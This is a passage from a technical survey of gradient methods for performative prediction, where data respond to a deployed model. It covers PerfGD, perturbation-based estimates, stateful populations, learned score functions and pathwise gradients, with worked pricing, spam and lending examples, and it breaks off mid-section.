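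In the pricing test, demand for each of five goods had a mean of about 6.5 minus 1.5 times the good's price, and a variance of 1. The optimal prices are around 2.2, and with the paper's constants they bring in total revenue of about 36. At the stable prices, around 4.4, mean demand is zero and so is revenue. PerfGD reached the optimal prices, while repeated gradient descent reached the stable ones.

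PerfGD began that test with 14 retraining steps, each closing 15 per cent of the remaining distance to the stable prices, at which the shop sells nothing. Prices moved about 90 per cent of the way there before PerfGD reversed them, and those deployments would cost a real shop money.

In the spam test, the feature averaged 1 in ordinary emails. In spam, it averaged −1 minus three times the filter's weight. PerfGD ended with a loss about 9 per cent below that of repeated gradient descent, while repeated full refits jumped between two much worse filters. But Izzo and colleagues built into PerfGD the assumptions that ordinary emails don't respond to the filter and that spammers react only to its weight. PerfGD therefore had to estimate only one slope, using 500 emails per deployment.

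The regression test had the largest gap. A model predicts an outcome as θx, where x is a feature with mean 1.67 and variance 1, and the actual outcome is 1.67(1 + θ)x plus noise. The outcome's coefficient on x therefore rises 1.67 times as fast as θ, and only a penalty on θ² keeps retraining from raising θ forever. Since x is continuous, each value of x has only one observed outcome, which is too few to estimate a separate mean for each value. Izzo and colleagues instead fitted the coefficient on x at each deployment and estimated how it changed with θ.

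PerfGD lowered the risk more than tenfold compared with retraining. With the paper's constants, the stable point is about 8, with a risk of about 202, and the optimal point is −0.84, with a risk of about 5.6.

In all of these tests, the data came from the family that PerfGD assumed, and the responses were smooth. The tests are good evidence that the estimate of J is accurate enough to be useful when the assumption holds.

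### When past decisions carry no information

PerfGD learns about the response only from its own movements. Hamaguchi and colleagues built a problem in which it never makes any. The decision has two components, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The data point is normal with a tiny variance and mean x + 0.5y + x², and the loss is the data point plus y²/2. The risk is then

R = x + 0.5y + x² + y²/2

The minimum is at x = y = −0.5, where the risk is −0.375. The direct term is (0, y), which is zero at the starting point (0, 0), so the initial retraining steps don't change the decision. All past decisions are therefore identical, every difference in Δθ is zero, and the pseudoinverse of a zero matrix is zero. PerfGD then estimates a distribution term of zero and doesn't move, although the true gradient there is (1, 0.5).

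Starting slightly off zero in y helps only partly. The retraining steps then change y, and PerfGD estimates how the data respond to y. It never changes x, so it keeps treating the slope in x as zero. It ends near (0, −0.5) with a risk of −0.125, a third of the possible gain.

Sampling noise can move a decision away from a stable point, but erratically. Suppose the trader starts PerfGD exactly at the stable point, −0.5, where the mean price is zero. The first step is then entirely due to sampling error. With a step size of 0.1, the estimated slope is 12 − 10r, where r is the error in the second sample mean divided by the error in the first. Larger samples don't help because they shrink both errors equally. The true slope is 2, but half the time the estimate falls outside the range from 2 to 22. The next step is likely to be large and poorly directed, although it does give the trader two decisions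 far enough apart to compare.

### Perturbing every component

Hamaguchi and colleagues avoid the problem by deploying extra decisions around the current one. At each step, their algorithm deploys θ and then, for each of the d components, θ with that component raised by h and θ with it lowered by h. It estimates the family's parameters from a batch of b data points at each deployment. The column of J for component i is then

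[f(θ + h e_i) − f(θ − h e_i)] / 2h

where e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm computes both terms of the gradient from the fitted distribution, with a formula or numerical integration, and takes a step. To keep the perturbed decisions within the allowed range, it can keep θ itself a distance h from the edge.

Comparing points on both sides of θ cancels the main effect of curvature. For a mean of √(1 + θ), the slope at 0 is 0.5. Comparing 0 with 0.2 gives 0.477, while comparing −0.2 with 0.2 gives 0.503. The squared error from curvature is now proportional to h⁴ instead of h², and the squared error from noise is still proportional to 1/(bh²). Hamaguchi and colleagues therefore set h = b^(−1/6), and prove that the mean squared error of the gradient is at most

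C₁/b + dC₂/b^(2/3)

for constants C₁ and C₂ that depend on the problem. For large samples the second part dominates, so halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data instead of sixteen.

The assumptions are also much weaker than in the PerfGD theorem. The risk need not be convex, and the gradient estimates need no lower limit. The loss can be any twice-differentiable function that grows no faster than a polynomial in the data. The family can be multivariate normal, Bernoulli, Poisson, log-normal or another regular exponential family, as long as its parameters vary smoothly with θ and the operator can estimate them at the usual rate. All members of the family must cover the same range of data, so the result does not apply to the lender whose credit limit sets the largest possible balance. Under these conditions the algorithm gets as close as desired to a point where the gradient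 is zero, or to its equivalent at the edge of the allowed range of θ, though that point could still be a poor local minimum.

For a decision with d components, each step needs 2d + 1 batches of data, each from a different decision. A shop with ten goods would have to deploy 21 sets of prices for each update. Hamaguchi and colleagues count data points rather than deployments, and their main tests used batches of only 2 to 20 points. The method therefore suits a simulator or a website that can change its prices every few minutes. A platform that deploys a few dozen models a year could take only one or two steps a year when optimising ten numbers.

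Their version with fewer deployments relies on J changing slowly. It estimates every column once, then renews one column every K steps in rotation. Later steps need three batches when they renew a column and one otherwise. With ten goods and K = 10, a hundred steps take about 140 deployments instead of 2,100, but each column is renewed only once every hundred steps. Hamaguchi and colleagues prove nothing about this version, but in their experiments it converged reliably, as did the full one, including on the problem where PerfGD stalls.

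They warn that both versions are sensitive to noise when the decision barely changes the data. The differences between perturbed deployments are then mostly sampling error, and an operator might do better to retrain.

Sometimes the operator can reduce the number of slopes instead. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) argues that people usually react to something simple that the model produces, such as a credit rating, rather than to its individual weights. If the data depend on θ only through one such number, the operator needs to estimate only how the data respond to that number. The operator already knows how the number depends on the weights, so the chain rule gives how the data respond to each weight. For a filter with a thousand weights, this leaves one unknown slope for each parameter of the family instead of a thousand. When Izzo and colleagues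 tested this method on a simulated problem, it converged faster than the version without the shortcut.

### Populations that react gradually

So far the data have responded to each decision at once. Brown et al. (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well. In terms of a family's parameters μ, this means

μ_t = m(θ_t, μ_{t−1})

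If the operator keeps θ fixed, the parameters settle at some long-run value μ*(θ). The aim is to minimise the risk at that value, which the operator can't observe without waiting.

Suppose the mean price moves only a fifth of the way each day towards 2θ + 1:

m(θ, μ) = 0.2(2θ + 1) + 0.8μ

Raising θ by one unit adds 0.4 to the mean price on the first day, but 2 in the long run. A trader who counts only the first day's effect stops where (2θ + 1) + 0.4θ = 0, at θ = −0.417. The risk there is −0.069, a little over half the gain available at θ = −0.25. *Stateful Performative Gradient Descent* (2021), a workshop paper, derives this stopping point for any speed of adjustment. The trader ends up closer to the stable point when the market adjusts more slowly.

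Izzo and colleagues' solution, stateful PerfGD, calculates the long-run slope from short-run ones. Once the parameters have settled, μ* = m(θ, μ*). Differentiating both sides and solving gives

dμ*/dθ = (I − ∂₂m)⁻¹ ∂₁m

Here ∂₁m is the immediate effect of the decision, ∂₂m is the share of the old state that carries over, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, which is the correct long-run slope. The operator estimates both derivatives by least squares on past differences, as in PerfGD, but each difference now includes the previous parameters as well as the decision. When θ and μ both have d components, this takes at least 2d past steps.

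When the population responds slowly, a small error in the carry-over causes a much larger error in the long-run slope. If the trader estimates the carry-over as 0.84 instead of 0.8, which is 5 per cent too high, the long-run slope comes out at 2.5, which is 25 per cent too high.

Izzo and colleagues also add a small random push to each step, so that past decisions differ in every direction. The push addresses the stalling problem, although they say one can often omit it in practice. They prove that, after T deployments, the smallest squared gradient is at most of the order of T^(−1/5) plus the fifth root of the error in μ. Halving the first term takes 32 times as many deployments.

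Their simulations converged much faster than that. In one, the loss was linear and the mean took up to 64 deployments to lose 99 per cent of its dependence on the past. Stateful PerfGD came close to the optimum within 50 deployments, before the population could have settled once. Ordinary PerfGD had to either wait for the population to settle or use unsettled data, and it did worse the more slowly the population reacted.

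Another simulation penalized spammers both for departing from their original message and for changing its current version, so they adapted gradually. Stateful PerfGD found the best filter in six deployments. Ordinary PerfGD also found it, with long waits between steps. Repeated gradient descent settled at a loss about 10 per cent higher.

Minimising the long-run risk ignores the losses the operator incurs in the meantime. Izzo and colleagues suggest minimising the total loss over the whole period as an alternative, which would bring the problem closer to reinforcement learning.

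### Assuming the wrong family

The harm from a wrong family depends on the loss. The trader's expected loss depends only on the mean price, so a method that gets the mean and its slope right can work even if the assumed shape is wrong. A wrong variance can still distort the estimate, however, depending on how the method calculates it. Suppose prices have a variance of 4 and the trader assumes 1. At θ = −0.5 the true distribution term is still −1. PerfGD multiplies the slope by the average of θz(z − μ) over the observed prices. That average is θ times the actual variance, so the estimate is −4. With this error in every step, the trader would stop at −0.1 instead of −0.25 and get 64 per cent of the available gain. Integrating over the assumed normal distribution, as Hamaguchi and colleagues do, gives −1, because the wrong variance then cancels. Estimating the variance from the sample would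 also fix the problem.

No such repair is possible if the assumed family leaves out the feature of the data that responds to the decision. Let the loss be z², and let z be normal with mean zero and standard deviation θ, where θ is the decision and lies between 1 and 5. The risk is θ², so the best decision is 1. An operator who assumes that only the mean can move will find that it doesn't and compute a distribution term of zero. The direct term is also zero, since θ doesn't appear in the loss. The operator therefore stays at the starting decision, even if it is 5, where the risk is 25 times the minimum.

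An operator can at least detect this mistake, because they can check the assumed family against the data at every decision they deploy. The spread of the data would differ from one deployment to the next, and a plot of any one sample against the fitted curve would show a bad fit if the assumed variance were wrong.

Izzo and colleagues justify using parametric families by arguing that optimising over a completely general distribution map is intractable. Even a misspecified model can help, as Lin and Zrnic (2024) found in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*. For spam filters, Izzo and colleagues cite evidence that the numerical features of text can be transformed to look normally distributed and still give state-of-the-art results on language tasks. This supports a normal model of ordinary text. But the features of spam might not stay normal when spammers try to get past a filter, because some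 would rewrite their messages and others wouldn't, splitting the spam into two groups.

A mixture of several normal distributions could describe such a split, and with enough components it can approximate any smooth density. But each component adds parameters, and the operator must estimate both their values and their slopes. When Izzo and colleagues tested PerfGD on a mixture of two, they gave it the component each data point came from and kept the proportions fixed. *Stateful Performative Gradient Descent* reports that when responses were gradual, the means and proportions of a mixture were hard to estimate accurately enough for the method to work.

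## Learning the log-density derivative without a formula for the density

Some methods depend entirely on the assumed family of distributions. For example, the score-based estimate of the distribution term that Cyffers and colleagues analyse is unbiased only because they assume normal noise. An operator who doesn't trust any family can instead learn the score, ∇_θ log p_θ(z), from samples. This requires either data from several nearby decisions or a simulator whose internal random draws can be observed.

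### Telling two deployments apart

Suppose the trader in the running example deploys θ = −0.55 and θ = −0.45 and records equally many prices under each. The trader then mixes the prices and trains a classifier to estimate the probability c(z) that a price z came from −0.45. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier satisfies

c(z) / (1 − c(z)) = p_{−0.45}(z) / p_{−0.55}(z)

The classifier therefore learns the ratio of the two densities without learning either one. *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "likelihood ratio trick".

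The mean prices are −0.1 and 0.1, so the log-ratio is

[(z + 0.1)² − (z − 0.1)²]/2 = 0.2z

Dividing by the step of 0.1 gives 2z, the exact score at θ = −0.5. Multiplying the loss, −0.5z, by this score and averaging gives −1, the correct distribution term.

The log-ratio is the integral of the score between the two deployed decisions, so dividing it by the step gives the average score over that interval. In the example, the score is linear in θ, so this average equals the score at the midpoint. For other smooth responses, the difference between the average and the midpoint score shrinks with the square of the step.

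The trader did not assume that prices were normally distributed, but had to choose a type of classifier. Logistic regression on z makes the log-ratio linear in z, which is correct here. If the decision changed the spread of prices, the log-ratio would contain a z² term, which this classifier could not fit. A neural network could learn either shape but would usually need more data.

With 10,000 prices per deployment, logistic regression estimates the slope of the score with a standard error of about 0.14, the same as the standard error from comparing the two sample means. For a single known loss, the trader doesn't need a classifier. The average of −0.5z is 0.05 under the first deployment and −0.05 under the second, and dividing the change by 0.1 also gives −1. Learning the score is more useful when the operator wants to evaluate many losses on the same data.

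### Steps that are too small or too large

Choi, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, show that for a small step h, the best classifier is approximately

c(z) ≈ 1/2 + h × score/4

At a price of 1, this gives a probability of 0.55. Even the best classifier would identify the right deployment only 54 per cent of the time, or 50.4 per cent with a step of 0.01.

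Learning the difference also barely lowers the classifier's log loss, the usual training objective. Always answering 50 per cent gives an average log loss of 0.693. The best classifier lowers this by 0.005 with a step of 0.1 and by 0.00005 with a step of 0.01. The reduction shrinks with the square of the step, so a step ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy.

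Large steps cause a different problem, which is that few data points fall where both densities are appreciable. A classifier can then separate the two distributions almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio badly. Choi and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions in two dimensions, whose means are 4 apart in each dimension.

They solve this by connecting the two distributions with a continuous path and learning how fast the log-density changes along it, a rate they call the "time score". *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster way to learn the time score, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the integral along the path with a weighted sum.

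The time score has the same form as the score, with time in place of θ. These methods can create the intermediate distributions by blending samples from the two ends, but a real population might not pass through those blends as the decision changes. To learn the population's score between two distant decisions, an operator has to deploy some of the decisions in between.

Each comparison also measures the score in only one direction. Changing the price of bread doesn't show how customers respond to the price of milk. For a shop with ten goods, comparing a higher and a lower price for each good takes 20 deployments, about as many as Hamaguchi and colleagues need when they know the family. Comparing each change with the current prices takes 11, but the estimates are then centred half a step away from the current decision.

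### Using a simulator's hidden choices

A simulator often makes many random choices before it produces a data point. Let v stand for all of these hidden choices. The density of the data alone is then an integral over every v that could have produced z:

p_θ(z) = ∫ p_θ(z, v) dv

This integral may be impossible to compute, even when the simulator's code gives the probability of each individual choice. The joint score, ∇_θ log p_θ(z, v), is much easier to compute because, as in a policy gradient, it is a sum over the individual steps, which the simulator can add up as it runs.

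Fisher's identity connects the two scores. Under the usual conditions for differentiating inside an integral,

∇_θ log p_θ(z) = (1/p_θ(z)) ∫ ∇_θ p_θ(z, v) dv

= ∫ ∇_θ log p_θ(z, v) · [p_θ(z, v)/p_θ(z)] dv

= E[∇_θ log p_θ(z, v) | z]

The fraction in square brackets is the conditional density of v given z, so the score of the data is the average joint score over the hidden choices that could have led to that data point.

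Regression can estimate this average. If t is the joint score and g(z) is any function of the data, then

E[(t − g(z))²] = E[(t − E[t | z])²] + E[(E[t | z] − g(z))²]

Only the last part depends on g, and it is zero when g(z) equals the score, E[t | z]. One can therefore run the simulator many times at a single θ, record z and t, and train a model to predict t from z by least squares.

For example, suppose the price z in the running example is the sum of a value v and independent noise. Both are normal with variance 0.5. The value has mean m = 2θ + 1, and the noise has mean zero. Only v depends on θ, so the joint score is 4(v − m). Given the price, the average of v − m is half of z − m, so the average joint score is 2(z − m), which is the score of the price itself.

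With 10,000 simulated prices from one decision, this regression estimates the slope with a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the classifier with 20,000 prices from two decisions. The regression also doesn't require choosing a step size.

If the simulator also supplies the losses, one can skip the regression and average the loss times the joint score, as in the score-function method and REINFORCE. The regression is necessary for computing the score of real data, where v is not recorded.

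### The 2018 experiments

Brehmer and colleagues introduced this regression as a general method for scientific simulators. They compare collecting joint scores to mining gold, because the scores take work to extract but are very valuable.

One of their tests used a Galton board, in which balls bounce through rows of nails into bins. The chance of bouncing left depended on the nail's position and on θ. The probability of each bounce is easy to compute, but the probability of reaching a bin is a sum over all paths that lead there. To estimate density ratios, methods trained on the joint score needed far fewer runs than a plain classifier did.

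In a predator–prey simulation with four parameters, adding the joint score improved the estimated ratios between nearby settings but worsened the estimated densities. This trade-off suits an operator who needs only the score.

The largest test simulated Higgs boson production, with 42 measurements per collision and two unknown parameters. Brehmer and colleagues simplified the simulated detector so that they could calculate the true answer. Their method RASCAL, which uses both joint scores and joint density ratios, needed about a hundred times less training data than a classifier.

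Regressing on the joint score at one reference setting needed even less data to do well, but its error stopped falling because that score does not describe distant settings. This limitation matters less for gradient descent, which needs the score only at the current decision. *Likelihood-free inference with an improved cross-entropy estimator* (2018), the follow-up to *Mining gold*, reports that when settings are far apart, a few samples with very large joint ratios often dominate the squared error.

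### Predicting the perturbation

Khoo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Fisher Score Estimation for Likelihood Maximization*, need no access to hidden choices. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw decisions θ′ from a normal distribution centred on the current θ, with standard deviation σ in each component.
2. Simulate data under each θ′.
3. Fit a linear function of the data, by least squares, to predict (θ′ − θ)/σ².

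The fitted function is the estimated score. This follows from Fisher's identity if we treat θ′ as the hidden choice. The current θ affects only the draw of θ′, and the derivative of that draw's log-density with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/σ². Sui, Pandey and Wandelt (2025) independently developed a similar method from this argument in *Fisher Score Matching for Simulation-Based Forecasting and Inference*.

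The result is the score of a smoothed density, averaged over the perturbed decisions. In the running example at θ = −0.5, the estimated slope is on average 2/(1 + 4σ²) instead of 2. With 20,000 prices, each from its own θ′, the errors are as follows:

| σ | Average estimated slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

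Khoo and colleagues bound the bias by roughly L√d σ times a density ratio, where L is the most the score can change per unit of θ. The ratio can be large when the data come from a decision far from θ. The distribution term uses data from θ itself, so this source of error mostly disappears.

The number of different decisions also matters. If the trader tried only 20 random values of θ′, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 32 per cent even with unlimited prices under each, because the method relies on the perturbations having a standard deviation of σ and the spread of 20 random draws can differ considerably from that. Deploying θ + σ and θ − σ equally often removes this error, but the trader is then comparing two decisions again. If the decision has d components, the operator needs at least d different perturbations.

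A linear function also can't represent every score. If the decision changes only the spread of a normal distribution, the best linear fit to the score is zero. This doesn't matter if the loss is linear in z, because the part of the score the fit misses is uncorrelated with z. If the loss is z², the operator can include z² as an input to the regression. The estimated distribution term is then right on average, apart from the error due to smoothing, whatever the distribution's shape.

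### Tests of direct score estimation

Khoo and colleagues tested their method against one that estimates the density by smoothing samples and then compares two perturbed settings. They first estimated the means of normal distributions with up to 100 dimensions, using 1,000 simulations in total. Their method stayed accurate as the dimension grew, while the alternative became less accurate.

They next estimated six cosmological parameters from simulated maps of how gravity bends light from distant galaxies, after compressing each map to six numbers. With 100 simulations in each of 100 steps, their method generally beat both the alternative and a neural network trained to model the density.

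The hardest test was to find the 50 inputs that would make an image generator reproduce a given handwritten digit. The method recovered the digit, but it used 22,500 simulations in each of 500 steps, a total of about 11 million.

Khoo and colleagues also tried a neural network in place of the linear function. It usually did worse, but it was small and they trained it for only ten iterations per step. Sui and colleagues had more success with networks trained on 100,000 simulations. In a two-parameter cosmology problem, their network learned the direction of the score accurately. It underestimated the score's size by about 40 per cent, but only at settings that were implausible given the data.

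*Likelihood-Free Inference via Structured Score Matching* (Jiang, Wang and Yang, 2026) builds known properties of the score into the network's design and training. The average score must be zero, and the average squared score must equal minus its average slope in θ. In the running example, the average squared score is 4 and the slope is −4.

Jiang and colleagues' method had the smallest errors for all five parameters of a stock-price model. For a queue with three parameters, it was about as accurate as a neural network that models the density. Its average errors were 0.037, 0.100 and 0.0039, and the network's were 0.033, 0.133 and 0.0040. Jiang and colleagues also tried Khoo and colleagues' method, but left it out of their main comparison because its results varied more.

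### From simulators to people

These four groups' experiments all come from simulation-based inference, where researchers use a simulator to find the parameters that best explain some fixed observations. None of the experiments tested the methods on a population that reacts to a deployed model, and most measured errors in parameters or density ratios rather than in the gradient of a risk.

The simulation budgets don't carry over to real deployments. A platform that deploys a few dozen models a year would need several years to try a hundred perturbed decisions. A website could try thousands of perturbed prices in a day by showing visitors different prices, but this would miss any reaction to its prices as a whole.

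The hidden choices of real people are also unavailable, since a shop records what customers buy but not everything that led them to buy it. An operator can use Fisher's identity only after writing a simulator of the population, which means assuming how people respond.

Such an assumption can be enough to find the score even when the original density is unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a loan model in which rejected applicants return with features copied from other applicants. If p is the original density, g_θ(z) the chance of rejection and C_θ its average over the original applicants, then

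p_θ(z) = p(z)(1 − g_θ(z) + C_θ)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes p, which leaves

∇_θ log p_θ(z) = (∇_θ C_θ − ∇_θ g_θ(z)) / (1 − g_θ(z) + C_θ)

The lender knows g_θ and can estimate C_θ and its gradient from a sample of the original applicants. This requires no further deployments, but the answer is right only if rejected applicants behave this way.

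## Differentiating through the response of each data point

L'Ecuyer repaired the queue example by moving part of the dependence on θ out of the density and into the loss. An operator who knows how each data point responds to the decision can move all of the dependence into the loss. The distribution term then contains no density or score.

### Moving the decision into the loss

Suppose we can write each data point as z = φ(u; θ), where u comes from a distribution that doesn't depend on θ. For a spammer, u could be the message they would send if there were no filter, and φ(u; θ) the version they send to get past filter θ. The risk is then

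R(θ) = E[ℓ(φ(u; θ); θ)]

The average is now over u, whose distribution is fixed, so we can differentiate inside it as in ordinary training. Since θ affects the loss both directly and through z, the chain rule gives

∇R(θ) = E[∇_θ ℓ(z; θ)] + E[J(u; θ)ᵀ ∇_z ℓ(z; θ)], with z = φ(u; θ)

J is the matrix of partial derivatives of φ, with one row for each component of the data point and one column for each component of the decision. The first average is the direct term, so the second is the distribution term. For each data point, it multiplies how fast the point moves as the decision changes by how fast the loss changes as the point moves.

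This is the pathwise gradient. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to 1983 work by Ho and Cao, who called it infinitesimal perturbation analysis. Machine learning researchers mostly call it the reparameterisation trick and began using it widely around 2014 to train models with hidden variables.

Cyffers and colleagues applied it to populations that react to a model. They assume that D(θ) is the distribution of φ(u; θ), where φ is differentiable and, for each θ, invertible. They call this a push-forward model, after the mathematical term for the distribution of a function applied to random draws. Their theorem writes the gradient above in terms of z, because the operator observes z but not u. They recover u from z with the inverse of φ and evaluate J at that u.

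The formula works in two earlier examples where the score formula failed. In the first example, balances are spread evenly between 0 and a credit limit θ, so z = θu, with u spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the loss is z, each data point contributes u · 1, and the average is 1/2, the correct slope, whereas the score formula gave −1/2. In the example from Miller and colleagues, every data point equals cθ, so there is no density. Each point moves at rate c and the loss changes by −βθ per unit of z, which gives the missing −cβθ.

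### Shifts

The simplest response adds the same amount s(θ) to every data point, so that z = u + s(θ). The slope of φ is then the same for everyone, and the distribution term is

J_s(θ)ᵀ E[∇_z ℓ(z; θ)]

where J_s is the table of slopes of s. The operator doesn't need to recover u or know anything about its distribution. They need only the rate at which the shift changes with the decision.

In the running example, z = u + 2θ and the loss θz has derivative θ with respect to z, so every data point contributes 2θ. At θ = −0.25, every sample gives an estimate of exactly −0.5. The score formula needed 225 prices to estimate this number with a standard error of 0.05.

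The pathwise formula also works when the trader is wrong about the shape of the distribution. It gives 2θ whatever the variance and whether or not prices are normal, whereas assuming the wrong variance caused errors in PerfGD.

The estimate of the whole gradient is still noisy, because the direct term is an average of prices. At θ = −0.25 its single-sample variance is 1. A trader who knew the density could reduce the variance to 0.5 by using the score formula with a baseline of 0.375.

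### Why the two formulas agree

For a shift in one dimension, p_θ(z) = p(z − s(θ)), where p is the density of u. Raising θ moves the whole curve to the right, which changes the density at a fixed z in the same way as moving z to the left. Therefore

∇_θ log p_θ(z) = −s′(θ) ∇_z log p_θ(z)

The left side is the score, and the right side is the data score multiplied by −s′(θ). In the running example s′ is 2, so the score is −2 times the data score.

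Substituting this into the distribution term, and using p_θ ∇_z log p_θ = ∇_z p_θ, gives

E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)] = −s′(θ) ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇_z p_θ(z) dz

Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the loss:

−∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇_z p_θ(z) dz = ∫ ∇_z ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

This step requires the product of the loss and the density to go to zero as z goes to ±∞. Multiplying by s′(θ) gives s′(θ) E[∇_z ℓ(z; θ)], the pathwise formula. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the same identity in any number of dimensions.

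A similar result holds for responses that aren't shifts. Let v(z) be the velocity of the data at z as θ increases. Probability moves without appearing or disappearing, so the change in density at each point equals the net flow into it. This is the continuity equation. Mohamed and colleagues explain that combining it with integration by parts turns the distribution term into the average of ∇_z ℓ times v.

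In two or more dimensions, many velocities produce the same change in density, and all of them give the right average. An operator therefore doesn't have to know how each person responds, as long as the assumed responses together produce the right distribution. The choice of velocity does affect the variance, however. Suppose the data are standard normal in two dimensions, the loss is z₁z₂, and the decision rotates every point about the origin. The distribution never changes, so the distribution term is zero. An operator who assumes that nobody moves gets zero from every data point, while one who uses the actual rotation gets z₁² − z₂², which averages to zero but has a variance of 4.

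### How much less noisy it is

Cyffers and colleagues compare the two formulas on the earlier baseline example, where the data are normal and the loss is half the squared distance between z and θ. The table below gives the variance of each component of the distribution term when that term is estimated from one data point. Each component of the data has variance 1 and shifts one for one with the matching component of θ.

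| Components | Distance from θ to the mean of the data | Pathwise | Score, no baseline | Score, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2,652 | 51 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 55.5 | 19.5 |

With 100 components, a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 data points with the pathwise formula. The score formula takes 5,100 with the best baseline and 265,200 with no baseline.

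The loss is a sum over all the components. The score formula multiplies this whole sum by the score for one component of θ, so noise from the other 99 gets into every estimate. The pathwise formula uses only z_i − θ_i, the slope of the loss in the component that moves. The score formula has a different problem in the last row, where the data are far from θ. The loss there is large, so the formula multiplies noise by a large number.

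Cyffers and colleagues say that other combinations of loss and distribution still need study. Mohamed and colleagues tested both formulas on a different task, fitting a normal distribution over the weights of a classifier for breast cancer data. The pathwise estimates were less noisy and training converged faster. With five samples per step, the score version needed a step size ten times smaller to avoid diverging.

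### Tests on classification

Cyffers and colleagues developed their method mainly for problems like spam filtering, where people in one class want to pass for members of the other. In their model, only spam responds to the filter. A filter with weights θ shifts the features of every spam email by Πθ, where Π is a matrix. If spam makes up a fixed share q of all email, the distribution term is qΠᵀ times the average of ∇_x ℓ over spam, where x is an email's features.

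They also prove that this problem often has no false minima, however strongly spammers respond. Suppose the filter rates each email by x·θ, and a higher rating makes it look more legitimate. If a spammer's original features are u, the rating after the response is

(u + Πθ)·θ = u·θ + θᵀΠθ

If the response never makes spam easier to detect, θᵀΠθ is never negative and is therefore convex in θ. The usual classification losses are convex and increase with the rating a spam email receives, so the risk is convex too. This result depends only on the direction of the response, whereas the condition from Miller and colleagues limits its strength to half of what retraining can tolerate.

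The extra term θᵀΠθ also penalises large weights, because a feature changes more when the filter relies on it heavily. This may explain why retraining with an ordinary penalty on the weights often works fairly well.

Cyffers and colleagues compared their method with retraining and with the score formula on simulated data:

- With two features and a logistic loss, all methods did equally well when the data didn't respond. Once they did, the methods that included the distribution term were more accurate. Retraining with a penalty came in between, and full refitting diverged unless the response was negligible.
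- With seven features, two of which responded, the score version was so erratic at some noise levels that it learned nothing. Where it did converge, the pathwise version was faster.
- On a real housing dataset, the task was to predict whether a house had a high price. Sellers could alter three features in the direction that raised the prediction. The pathwise method beat retraining as this response grew stronger.

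Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues later ran both versions on a pricing problem with 100 products. Both reached the optimal prices, but the score version first needed a series of retraining steps to learn how demand responds, whereas the pathwise version starts with the response function.

They also used the pathwise formula to train a small neural network on credit records. They did not use the score version because nobody knows the density of such data. Applicants changed their features from x₀ to x₀ + ε∇_x f(x₀; θ), where f is the network's output and ε is the strength of the response. The slope of this response is ε times a second derivative of f, which standard software can compute. But a real bank sees only the altered features, so it would have to solve for x₀ first.

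The researchers invented the responses, as is usual in this field, so these results are evidence only of how well the pathwise formula works when the response function has the right form.

### When the response function is wrong or unknown

For a shift, an error in the response rate causes the same percentage error in the distribution term. If a trader thinks each unit of θ adds 3 to the price when it really adds 2, the term will be 50 per cent too large.

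The operator can estimate the rate from past deployments. Cyffers and colleagues did this by regression in one test and got results very similar to those with the true rate. Du and colleagues caution that finding an appropriate model of the response can itself be challenging.

### Jumps in the loss

The pathwise formula needs a loss that changes without jumps as the data point moves. Suppose the loss is 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise, and z = u + θ with u standard normal. At θ = 0, the slope of the risk is 0.399, the height of the normal curve at zero. But the loss is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its slope is zero for almost every data point and the pathwise estimate is zero. The score formula gives the correct 0.399 because it doesn't differentiate the loss with respect to z.

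*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) derives the missing term for the general case. The true gradient is the usual pathwise average plus a contribution from each boundary where the function jumps. Almost no data point lies exactly on a boundary, but a small change in θ carries some points across it. Here the contribution is the size of the jump, times the speed at which the data move with θ, times their density at the threshold, which is 1 × 1 × 0.399. An operator who uses this correction still has to estimate a density, but only at the boundary.

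### Jumps in the data

Jumps in the response cause the same failure. In the shop, daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean 10 − 2θ. If the price rises by a tiny amount, sales stay the same on most days and fall by one on a few. The slope of each day's sales is therefore zero, so the pathwise estimate of the distribution term at a price of 2 is 0 instead of 4. If the shop sold flour by weight, with sales of u − 2θ kilograms, each day would contribute (−2)(−2) = 4.

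Labels often behave like this. In the loan example, a borrower either repays or defaults, and the lender's forecasts slightly change the probability of default. A small change in θ flips a few borrowers' outcomes and leaves the rest unchanged. At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the pathwise estimate of the distribution term is 0, but the true value is −0.1. A lender using the pathwise estimate would therefore stay at the stable point, just as it would if it were retraining.

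The fix is easy when there are only two outcomes. The lender replaces each borrower's loss with its probability-weighted average over repayment and default, then differentiates that average. To do this, the lender needs to know how the probabilities change with θ.

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) replaces a discrete variable with a differentiable continuous approximation. This suits variables inside a model better than real outcomes, since the loss would have to be defined for a loan outcome 70 per cent of the way from default to repayment. One can also use the pathwise formula for features that change smoothly and the score formula for outcomes that jump. Mohamed and colleagues describe software that combines the two automatically.

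The pathwise formula also fails for the loan model in which rejected applicants return with features copied from other people. If the lender becomes slightly stricter, it rejects a few more applicants, and their features jump while everyone else's stay the same. The lender can still compute the score, as shown earlier. For a single continuous feature, some smooth motion would produce the same change in distribution, but calculating that motion requires the density.

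### When the score formula is less noisy

The pathwise formula can be the noisier of the two even when both are valid. Mohamed and colleagues compare them on the loss exp(−kz²), which has a peak at zero that gets narrower as k increases. The data are normal with mean θ = 1 and variance 1. The single-sample variances are approximately as follows:

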